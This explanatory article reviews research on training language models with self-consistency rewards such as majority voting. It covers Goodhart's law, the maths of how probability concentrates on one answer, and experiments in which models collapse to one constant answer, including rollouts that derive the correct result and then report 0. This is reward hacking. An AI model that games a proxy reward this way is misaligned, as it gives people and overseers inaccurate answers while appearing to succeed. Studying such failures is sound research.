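# How optimising a single consistency metric reduces variety and hides errors in generative models

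## What consistency metrics measure and why they are used

A consistency metric is a score for how closely a generative model's outputs agree with each other, with a reference, or with a source. Developers use these scores to compare systems, to choose one answer out of many and, increasingly, to train models. They do so mainly because agreement is easier to check than correctness. A line of code can compare two answers without the expert, test suite or answer key needed to tell whether either is right. Agreement also tends to go with quality, since a model that solves a problem correctly by several routes will usually reach the same result each time. But a model can also score well by repeating one mistake, dropping valid alternatives or generating video with hardly any motion, and maximising the score may lead to any of these.

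### A model as a distribution over outputs

Given a prompt, a generative model assigns a probability to every possible output and draws one at random from that distribution. A complete response drawn this way is called a rollout. Suppose a language model's final answer to a maths question is A in 50% of rollouts, B in 30% and C in 20%, and the correct answer is B.

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread across the answers. It is the average of −log p, weighted by each answer's probability p. The 50/30/20 split has an entropy of 1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If training changed the split to 90/5/5, entropy would fall to 0.39 nats. It reaches zero when one answer has all the probability.

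Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the standard formula, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where Q is the starting distribution and P the new one. If the probabilities of three outcomes change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 90%, 5% and 5%, the divergence is 0.37 nats.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With B at 30%, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. After the shift to 90/5/5, pass@10 drops to 0.40. In practice, evaluators don't know the true success rate and have to estimate it from a batch of n samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting the observed success rate into this formula underestimates pass@k. Its unbiased estimator calculates the probability that k answers drawn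 from the batch without replacement are all wrong, then subtracts it from 1. With three correct answers in a batch of ten, this gives a pass@5 of 0.92, compared with 0.83 from the naive formula.

Reinforcement learning samples rollouts, gives each one a numerical reward and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more probable. A common objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Suppose the reward is 1 for answer A and 0 for anything else. The shift to 90/5/5 then raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, while the penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.04. The objective increases even though A is wrong, because it does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

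### What the scores compare

Researchers have no agreed definition of consistency. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. Sorting the metrics by what they compare is more useful than sorting them by definition.

Some metrics compare several samples for one prompt, or for paraphrases of it. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, gives examples. Consistency Rate is the agreement among a model's predictions for the same input across different prompts or random seeds. Response Consistency uses a set of paraphrases, for example 15, and measures the share of replies that make the most common factual claim. If 12 of the 15 replies give the same date for a battle, the score for that set is 0.8, whether or not the date is right. Researchers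 use these scores because they want models to be correct, or at least reliable. The scores also depend on the sampling settings. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable, can make a model look less consistent than it normally is.

Other metrics compare the parts of a single output. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for video generators, uses an image network called DINO to turn each frame into a list of numerical features. Its subject-consistency score is the similarity of those features across frames. A second network, CLIP, does the same for the background. The goal is a believable world, in which a cat, for example, stays the same cat throughout the clip. A completely static video can also score well on these measures, so *VBench* scores the amount of motion separately.

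The third comparison is between an output and something outside it. *Preserve, Reveal, Expand* (2026), a paper on video editing, uses VBench to check whether the subject and background match the image from which the video started, as well as whether they stay stable over time. In summarisation, factual consistency means that the summary does not contradict its source document. The goal in both cases is fidelity to what the user supplied. A faithful output is not necessarily true or useful. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake, and a summary that copies out one sentence contradicts nothing but may leave out important points.

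### Voting with a fixed model

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency voting, the best-known use of agreement among samples, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and returned the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single solution built from the most likely next word at each step. The smallest model they tried, UL2-20B, gained only 3.2 percentage points. Neither gain required labels or further training.

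Wang and colleagues' explanation was that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to lead to the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to lead to different answers. Voting therefore depends on variety. It was less accurate when they replaced random sampling with beam search, which produces less diverse solutions. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

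A correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, so voting works in the long run only if that answer is correct. A correct answer with 40% of the probability beats six wrong ones with 10% each. In the earlier example, the correct answer B has 30% and the wrong answer A has 50%, so extra samples make A more certain to win, even as pass@k climbs towards 1. Bay and Yearick sampled a small Llama model 256 times on each of 500 competition problems. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, and the vote was correct on 45%. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where the model's errors were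 spread across different wrong answers.

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to answer many individual questions correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small models on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples for each question. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because a minority of questions had large gains, of up to 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

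Those were weak models answering hard questions, and Llama started close to chance. Stronger models do much better. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition-mathematics questions. A majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was correct in 87.7% of cases.

For agents that act over many steps, voting adds little. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a gain of 0 to 2 points, because an early wrong action commits a run to the wrong path and the runs then fail in the same way. Agreement was more useful as a filter. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left roughly 40% of the questions unanswered.

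None of these experiments changes the model. If the vote picks answer A, the model still gives answer B 30% of the time, and someone with a better way of checking can find it. *TTRL* (2025), which introduced test-time reinforcement learning, instead trains the model on the result of the vote. It finds the majority answer among the rollouts for each unlabelled question, then gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that matches it and 0 to the rest. *TTRL* reports that the trained model can outperform the vote that supplied its rewards. But each vote now changes the distribution that the next vote samples from, so answer B is no longer guaranteed to keep its 30%.

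### Goodhart's law

Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the actual goal. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens and notes that they often occur together.

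Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, and it affects every imperfect metric. If the metric equals the goal plus random noise, then choosing the highest scores also favours results that the noise happened to raise. A team that tests fifty versions of a video model on a hundred prompts and keeps the one with the best frame consistency should expect that version to score somewhat lower on new prompts.

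In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the metric beyond the range where its correlation with the goal was observed. Among ordinary video clips, higher similarity between frames usually means a steadier subject, but a frozen image gets the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

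Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the metric without changing whatever linked it to the goal. A model that has learned a topic well gives answers that are both correct and alike, so agreement and accuracy rise together. Setting the sampling temperature to zero also makes the answers alike, but it doesn't add to what the model has learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which longer answers score well because informative answers happen to be long, and training then makes answers longer without making them more informative.

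The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. For example, if a company pays annotators for matching one another, they can all pick the most common label without reading the text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

### How much harm a proxy can do

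El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the metric and the goal. They ask what happens to G as one keeps only the candidates with ever higher M. If ξ is independent of G, the answer depends on how often ξ takes extreme values. When G and ξ both follow a bell curve, extreme values are very rare, and G keeps improving even though its correlation with M slowly weakens. When ξ has a heavy tail, so that huge values are uncommon but still expected, and G has an upper limit, G first rises and then falls back to its level without selection, because by then very high scores almost always come from very large errors.

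El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, with a heavy-tailed discrepancy between metric and goal, keeping less than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive even when the two have a correlation of 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit falls to 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. In the bell-curve case little changes, as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy. But the paper also gives a heavy-tailed example in which large discrepancies occur mainly where the goal is low, and optimising the metric drives the goal down to its minimum. Here a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, whereas in the independent case lighter tails are safer. This is only one artificial example,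 but it shows that the shape of the tail alone does not determine whether optimising the metric harms the goal.

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty cannot be relied on when reward errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can stay very close to its starting point and collect enormous reward from a few rare outputs without improving. They add that a bounded reward prevents this. A reward for matching the majority is always 0 or 1, so it is bounded, but it can still fail because its error may depend on the goal. In the example with A, B and C, every rollout that ends in the wrong answer A earns 1 and every rollout that ends in the correct answer B earns 0, so the error on that question works directly against the goal.

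### When the model supplies its own votes

A model trained on majority answers produces the votes that score it, whereas in Goodhart's own field the people who set a target are separate from the economy that responds to it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as the expected value of r(y, y\*), where y is a rollout and y\* is the majority answer among rollouts from the same model. If the majority answer is false, training still rewards it, which increases its share of the vote and makes it more likely to be the majority answer in the next round. In the example, A might go from 50% to 60% and then to 75%. Researchers call this movement of probability towards already favoured answers sharpening. In the extreme case, a model ends up giving the same answer to every prompt.

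More sampling corrects only part of the error in majority votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this error into two components. The first is chance variation in a finite sample. When two answers have probabilities of 40% and 38%, 16 rollouts can easily put the less probable one ahead, and a larger sample makes that less likely. The second is bias, where the model's most probable answer is wrong. This bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, because a model that gives answer A half the time produces the same pattern of votes whether A is right or wrong.

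## How rewarding agreement concentrates a model's answers

A short calculation shows how quickly the majority answer to a single question gains probability if training fully optimises between one vote and the next. Real training takes much smaller steps, so the gain is slower and which answer wins can depend on chance.

### What one full round does

As before, training maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty,

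Σ P(y) r(y) − β D(P‖Q),

where r(y) is the reward for rollout y, P is the trained model's distribution and Q is that of the reference model, from which the penalty is measured. The solution is

P\*(y) = Q(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. With P\* defined this way, the objective equals β log Z − β D(P‖P\*). The first term is the same for every P, and the divergence is zero when P = P\* and positive otherwise, so P\* is the only maximum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with Lagrange multipliers and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the starting model. Because the formula only multiplies existing probabilities, an answer that the model never gives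 stays at zero.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, apply this formula to the majority-vote reward. Rollouts that match the majority answer earn 1, so their weight is e^(1/β). All others earn 0 and have a weight of 1. If the majority answer starts with share p, its new share is

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Its odds, p/(1 − p), have therefore grown by a factor of e^(1/β). Nothing in the formula refers to the correct answer.

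Suppose β = 1, so that each round multiplies the odds by 2.72. A wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.40, the correct one with 0.35, and five other answers share the remaining 0.25 equally.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Correct answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Five other answers together | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

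Pass@10, the probability that ten samples include at least one correct answer, falls from 0.99 to 0.15 after four rounds. If the correct answer had started with a probability of 0.40 and the wrong one with 0.35, the same process would have concentrated the model's samples on the correct answer.

The speed comes partly from the all-or-nothing vote, which turns a lead of five percentage points into the largest possible difference in reward. He and colleagues also give the formula for EMPO, which rewards each rollout with the share of rollouts that give the same answer. In the example, the two leading answers would earn rewards of 0.40 and 0.35, and the first round would raise the wrong answer's share only to 0.44. The leading answer still gains on the others, but only slightly when its lead is narrow.

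### What the penalty is measured from

The odds multiply again in each round only if the reference model is updated too. The calculation by He and colleagues starts each round from the current model and measures the penalty relative to that model. Wang and colleagues' training method also resets the reference at every step. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, instead measure the penalty relative to the initial model throughout, although they train on a different reward.

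The choice between a fixed and a moving reference matters a great deal when β is large. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the probability of the wrong answer in the example rises to 0.64 and stops, because the second round has the same optimum as the first. With a moving reference, it keeps rising towards 1, and a larger β only increases the number of rounds this takes. At β = 10, the first round raises it from 0.40 to 0.42.

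A small β gives little protection in either case. He and colleagues trained without a penalty by default and also tried β = 0.005, which delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They attribute the weak effect to the reward and the penalty pulling in opposite directions. A simpler reason is that, under the formula, a single round at β = 0.005 would multiply the odds by e^200, so even a penalty measured from the initial model would allow almost complete concentration.

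### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues turn the repeated multiplication into a theorem about training with one update per vote. It has two assumptions:

- the same answer wins every vote;
- the share of that answer rises at every update.

By the theorem, the share p converges geometrically to 1, with the missing share, 1 − p, multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each update. In the limit, the model produces only rollouts that end in the first majority answer. These rollouts still reach it by different routes, in the same proportions to each other as at the start.

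The proof in the appendix shows that the share converges to 1 if every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's full optimum. A rising share alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, a share that goes from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475 and 0.4875, halving its distance to 0.5 each time, keeps rising but never passes 0.5. The factor e^(−1/β) applies only when each update reaches the full optimum. If β = 1 and each update covers a tenth of the distance, the gap between the share and 1 shrinks by about 6% per update in the late stages, compared with 63% for full optimisation.

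The proof also has a small error because it uses the late rate of progress as a minimum for the whole process, although progress is slower at first. In the first full round of the example, the missing share falls from 0.60 to 0.36, a drop of 41%. The conclusion still holds because the majority share never falls below its starting value, which guarantees some minimum rate of progress.

He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training a model separately on each of four problems from MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. They used 1,024 rollouts per vote to keep sampling noise low. On each problem, the most common answer never changed, and its share rose at each of the first ten steps. The shares ranged from 7% to 15% after the first step and from 98.5% to 99.8% by step 50. An answer with a small initial share can therefore take over, as long as it is more common than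 each of the others.

A second experiment is less convincing. He and colleagues took one vote on each of 1,024 prompts, then made 1,024 updates using those fixed rewards. The average agreement reward reached 1.0, which they took as confirmation that training can reach the predicted optimum. But they define that reward by comparing rollouts with each other, and accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero in the same run. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy a majority vote by answering "0" to every problem, so full agreement does not show that the model kept each prompt's original majority answer.

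### What changes with single gradient steps

The theorem's rate cannot be right for training that takes one gradient step per vote. The model and its reference are identical at the start of a round, so the KL penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The first step is therefore the same for every value of β.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) analysed the simplest version of such training in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. The model has a separate score, called a logit, for each option, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. With fixed rewards and exact gradients, the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and they prove that it cannot shrink at a faster rate. If the majority answer never changes, its share therefore still goes to 1, but each step covers a smaller and smaller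 fraction of the remaining distance, so the appendix's stronger assumption fails.

The slowdown occurs because training compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group, so a unanimous group produces no update. When 99% of rollouts give the majority answer, 92% of groups of eight are unanimous.

A large network need not follow this idealised rate. On one of the four MATH-500 problems, the majority answer's share rose from 79.9% at step 20 to 99.0% at step 50, and the share of all other answers fell by between 32% and 50% in every five steps. Over that short range, the decline looks closer to geometric than to 1/t.

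Gradient steps also change the relative probabilities of the losing answers. A full round multiplies them all by the same factor, so the correct answer in the example stays seven times as likely as each of the five rare ones. A gradient step changes each answer's logit in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. At the start of the example, the change is +0.24 for the wrong majority answer, −0.14 for the correct answer and −0.02 for each rare answer, all multiplied by the learning rate. The correct answer's logit falls the most because it is the most probable of the losing answers. By the same rule, common routes to the majority answer gain more than unusual ones, so the theorem's claim that these routes keep their relative proportions holds for full optimisation but not for simple gradient steps.

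Rewarding exploration can change the distribution of answers that a model ends up with after training. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) modelled training on one problem as a continuous process to find which final distributions are stable. Below a threshold strength of exploration, only collapsed distributions are stable. For a bonus given to rare answers, they calculate this threshold as 1/log(G − 1), where G is the number of rollouts per vote, or 0.51 for eight rollouts. The threshold is two to three times higher if the bonus is added after the rewards are normalised within the group.

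### When the same answer does not win every vote

The theorem also assumes that one answer wins every vote, which is the shakier assumption in practice. He and colleagues argue that it holds when the number of rollouts is large enough. They say that even the eight they normally use are reasonably stable, but their check used 1,024.

The assumption fails in this example with eight rollouts. The wrong answer has a probability of 0.40 and the correct one 0.35, but the wrong answer gets more votes in only 49% of groups. The correct answer gets more in 36%, and they tie in the rest. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed to identify the most probable answer grows with the inverse square of its lead. For a lead of 0.05, the paper's formula gives about 2,400 samples for 95% reliability.

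Larger votes would make the assumption true, but here, as with a fixed model, they would only make the wrong answer more certain to win. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that a calibration set can hide this if the model's top answer is correct on most of the set's questions, because larger votes then appear to be better in general.

### How early votes decide a close race

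When each vote includes only a few answers, the correct answer can win a few times early, take the lead and then benefit from the feedback that had been working against it. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely this is.

Suppose the correct answer gets four of the eight rollouts in one vote, a wrong answer gets three and another answer gets one. Training raises the correct answer's logit by 0.25 times the step size and lowers the other two logits by 0.19 and 0.06 times the step size, respectively. The next vote may reverse this change, but the leading answer wins more often on average, so its lead over the runner-up tends to grow. A few votes can reverse a small lead, but reversing a large one would take a long run of unlikely votes.

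Let g be the starting gap between the logits of the two leading answers, which equals log(p₁/p₂). Let η be the effective step size, the learning rate multiplied by how strongly the parameters move that gap. If each answer has its own logit, the lock-in law is

P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(N > g / (σ√η)),

where N is a standard normal variable. The constant σ adds up the noise of all the votes, with early votes counting more because later training amplifies their effect. The law is exact in the limit of small steps, for starting gaps comparable to √η. It is already accurate at moderate step sizes. For two answers, groups of eight, a step size of 0.1 and a gap equal to σ√η, the exact probability is 15.7% and the law gives 15.9%.

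In the running example, g = log(0.40/0.35) = 0.134. For three answers with the third at 0.25 and groups of eight, Hwang and colleagues compute a σ of 0.461. The correct answer, which starts behind, has an 18% chance of winning at a step size of 0.1 and a 2% chance at 0.02. Smaller steps average over more votes before either answer pulls ahead, so they favour the initial leader. Like the odds formula, the law doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a correct answer that started in the lead would have the same 18% and 2% chances of losing.

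When several answers are tied or nearly tied, the winner is the one whose starting logit is largest after independent normal noise is added to each. If an answer starts clearly behind the leaders, its chance of winning goes to zero as the steps get smaller.

### How shared parameters shift the boundary

A neural network computes the logits for all answers from the same parameters, so an update that lowers one answer's logit also changes the others. Hwang and colleagues describe these links with a kernel, a matrix that shows how pushing on each logit affects the rest.

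As training lowers the probability of the trailing answers, it also lowers that of whichever leading answer is more strongly linked to them. That answer must therefore start ahead to have an even chance of becoming dominant. In one constructed example, where a third answer has 20% of the probability, it needs about 41.7% against its rival's 38.3%. If it starts with less, the rival is more likely to become dominant.

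Hwang and colleagues give a closed formula that adds this shift to the starting gap. In the running example, with a step size of 0.1 and the kernel they constructed, the correct answer's chance rises from 18% to 37%. If the links favoured the wrong answer equally strongly, it would fall to 7%. Two questions with identical starting probabilities can therefore have quite different outcomes, and the votes alone are not enough to predict the outcome for each question.

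### Tests on multiple-choice questions

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. They chose 500 ten-option questions for each of three models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered with a single letter, without any reasoning. The main experiments had almost 13,000 runs. Each run added small adapters to the model and trained them on one question until any one letter reached a probability of 95%.

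Before training, Hwang and colleagues measured the kernel for each question and simulated the race 2,000 times with that kernel held fixed. They saved these predictions and compared them with those of a logistic regression that used the starting gap, the largest probability and the entropy. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to outcomes from the same set of runs. They scored both methods with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The simulation scored 0.149 for the smaller Qwen model, 0.143 for Llama and 0.117 for the larger Qwen. The regression's scores were higher by 0.075, 0.084 and 0.066, respectively.

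The closed formula did almost as well as the simulation, while the law without the shift did badly. These scores cover runs in which a check before training found that the two leaders would stay ahead of the other letters:

| Model | Simulation | Formula with the shift | Law without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |

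The starting gap therefore predicts a real network's behaviour poorly unless one also knows how the answers are linked. Even the simulation ranked questions by risk better than it estimated exact probabilities. Its predictions were somewhat too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the larger one, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the predictions are calibrated. In the runs the check flagged, a third letter often won, which no formula for two leaders can predict.

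A correct answer that started in second place sometimes won by chance. For the smaller Qwen model, the most common answer was initially wrong and the second most common was correct on 113 questions. On these questions, the correct answer won 19% of the runs with four rollouts per vote, 15% with eight or sixteen, and 12% with thirty-two. The simulation had predicted between 19% and 11%. As the theory implies, the wrong answer was more likely to win when each vote used more rollouts.

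Once a letter reached 95% probability on a question, no other letter overtook it during the rest of training. This held in all 1,792 cases, which came from 14 sets of 64 questions. Each set was used for 300 training steps with each of two optimisers, so every question in a set is counted twice. This is strong evidence that a letter's lead lasts within runs of this length, but it does not cover longer training or methods that deliberately push probability back towards other answers.

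The experiments also omit much of how a model learns to reason. The theory assumes a fixed list of single-token answers, and the training used no KL penalty or exploration bonus. Free-form answers, long reasoning and larger models remain untested. Decisions came earlier than predicted, after about half the expected number of steps for Llama, because the kernel grew late in training.

Training on several questions at once also affects which answer wins, because an update for one question shifts the answers to the others. In sets of 64, the initial leader won 68% of the time, close to the simulation's prediction of 67%, compared with 83% when the same questions were trained separately. A question's own votes accounted for 80% of the total push on its gap in sets of two, but only 8% in sets of 64, with the rest coming from votes on other questions.

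## What happens when language models are trained on their own majority vote

In larger training runs, which cover thousands of questions instead of 64, accuracy at first rises almost as fast as it does with gold labels, the known correct answers. With longer training, accuracy often falls, and in some runs the model ends up giving the same final answer to every question.

### A rise and then a collapse

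Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, observed both stages with a method they call self-rewarded training. It uses the same 0-or-1 reward as test-time reinforcement learning, but mostly on large training sets instead of the test questions. At each step, the program takes 16 problems, samples 32 rollouts for each from the current model, counts the votes and updates the model once. The vote excludes rollouts without a readable answer, and the program skips a problem if all its rollouts are excluded.

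The update compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other 31. If 20 rollouts give the majority answer, each of them receives a reward of 1, which is 0.39 above the others' average of 19/31, and training makes it more probable. Each of the remaining 12 receives 0, which is 0.65 below the others' average of 20/31, and becomes less probable.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model with extra training in mathematics, on three sets of problems: MATH (12,000 training problems), a collection from the American competition AIME (919), and DAPO (17,398, mainly from a website for competition training). They also trained the model with gold labels for comparison. They measured accuracy on problems from outside the training sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another competition, AMC), averaging over 32 samples per problem.

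At its peak, training on majority votes roughly doubled the model's original accuracy on all three training sets. On MATH and the older AIME problems, it matched the best accuracy of gold-label training, within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, accuracy rose about as fast as with gold labels and peaked between roughly 400 and 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy of gold-label training. It then fell sharply, while gold-label training kept improving.

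The early gains are possible because the majority answer from 32 rollouts is right more often than a single rollout, which makes it a better training target. This advantage shrinks as training makes the rollouts agree, and once all 32 give the same answer, the vote is exactly as accurate as any one of them. Most of the remaining updates come from problems on which the rollouts still disagree, where the majority answer is less reliable.

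As accuracy on DAPO fell, the agreement reward jumped towards its maximum and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. By step 1,200, the model was answering every problem with 1 and a few unrelated tokens. One response that Shafayat and colleagues print is the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. Accuracy peaked before training had completed one full pass through DAPO, which takes about 1,090 steps, so repeated exposure to the same problems cannot explain the decline.

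The results on MATH and AIME do not show that voting is safe on easier problems. Accuracy on MATH also collapsed when training continued beyond two passes, or about 1,500 steps. The AIME run may have ended too early for accuracy to collapse, because its ten passes over 919 problems took only about 570 steps. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was stable on MATH, had mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

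### Why one answer to every prompt earns full reward

The vote compares a rollout only with other rollouts for the same prompt. If all 32 rollouts for a geometry problem end in 1, then 1 is the majority answer and every rollout earns the maximum reward. The same is true for any other prompt, so always answering 1 is an optimal policy under the agreement reward, as Shafayat and colleagues point out. This policy is also hard to leave, because unanimous votes produce no update.

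But any policy that always gives the same answer to a given prompt also earns full reward, including one that always answers correctly. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on just the 30 questions of AIME 2024, its answers to almost every question became unanimous and its accuracy stayed high. The convergence theorem described earlier also predicts a separate winner for each prompt. It explains why rollouts for one prompt become unanimous, but not why different prompts would all end in the same answer.

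A KL penalty favours each prompt's original majority answer, but only slightly here. If an answer starts with probability q, making every rollout end in it requires a divergence of at least −log q. That is 0.7 nats for an answer that starts at 50% and 6.9 nats for one that starts at 0.1%. Shafayat and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, so choosing the rare answer over the common one adds 0.006 to the penalty, compared with a maximum reward of 1.

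They explain the constant answer by saying that a model can learn it more easily than it can learn to solve the problems, especially hard ones. This may work through the rule for single gradient steps. Suppose one shared parameter raises the logit of the answer 1 on every prompt. On 5% of prompts, 1 is already the majority answer, with half the rollouts, so each of these prompts pushes the parameter up by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25. On the other 95%, 1 has only 2% of the rollouts and some other answer has 50%, so each pushes the parameter down by 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. The average push is +0.003, so training makes 1 more common on every prompt, even though it is the majority answer on only 5% of them.

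The downward push grows as 1 becomes more common. If the other figures stay the same, the upward and downward pushes balance when 1 reaches about 2.6% on the prompts where it loses. The model's answers are more scattered on harder problems, and if the leading answer on those prompts has 10% of the rollouts instead of 50%, the balance point is about 13%. Before reaching it, 1 overtakes the leading answer and wins the vote, and from then on these prompts push it up as well. This reversal cannot happen with gold labels, or with votes taken once before training, because a losing answer gets no reward however common it becomes. Prompts affect each other in far more complicated ways in real networks, and Shafayat and colleagues did not test this mechanism. But it would explain their observation that the model collapsed sooner on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems.

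### Correct working followed by a 0

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a stranger case of constant-answer collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 problems in physics, chemistry and biology, each of which the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts before training. Each vote used 16 rollouts, eight of which went into the update. Accuracy rose for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps.

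In two published rollouts from training step 846, the model works out the correct answer but then gives 0 as its final answer. One problem asks how to prepare a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348 from 100 g of water, and the working correctly arrives at 0.2 moles of sucrose, or 68.4 g. The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction of −kω, and the working correctly arrives at τ₀/k. Both rollouts earn a reward of 1 because all the other rollouts for those problems also end in 0.

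In these two rollouts, the model could still solve the problem but had stopped reporting the result. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has broader evidence that this can happen. It tested models on two programming benchmarks and MMLU-Pro before and after they collapsed in mathematics training. Models trained by majority vote scored about the same after the collapse as before it, while those trained on entropy or self-certainty, two measures of the model's own confidence, got worse because their repetitive writing carried over to the new tasks.

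The working does not always stay intact, however. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, random tokens replaced it. The agreement reward depends only on the final answer, so it is unaffected by whether the model keeps its working. The random text was still not optimal for the training objective, because unlikely tokens add to the KL penalty without earning any reward. Random text also makes collapse harder to detect from the average entropy over all tokens, a common diagnostic, because the tokens in that run were close to random even though the final answers hardly varied.

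Rahman and colleagues document a model answering 0 to every prompt only in their science run, but majority voting failed much more widely in their experiments. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with it, in both mathematics and science. With other models, the training reward rose while test performance fell, as happened with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in mathematics. A model can fail this way without giving the same answer to every prompt, by becoming more confident in a different wrong answer to each one. It is not entirely clear which model collapsed on science, because the main text and the printed rollouts name Qwen2.5-3B, but the appendix names Qwen2.5-1.5B when it describes the results.

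Specialising in mathematics does not always prevent collapse, because the model that collapsed when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on DAPO was a larger member of the same Qwen2.5-Math series. Rahman and colleagues used about a seventeenth as many problems as Shafayat and colleagues, and filtered out the hardest ones.

### Five rewards and how they fail

Like majority voting, several other rewards need no gold labels. They use the probabilities a model assigns to its own tokens, so they measure confidence within one rollout instead of agreement between rollouts. He et al. compared majority voting with four such rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems and tuned the training settings for each reward.

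| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | A final answer that matches the most common one | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
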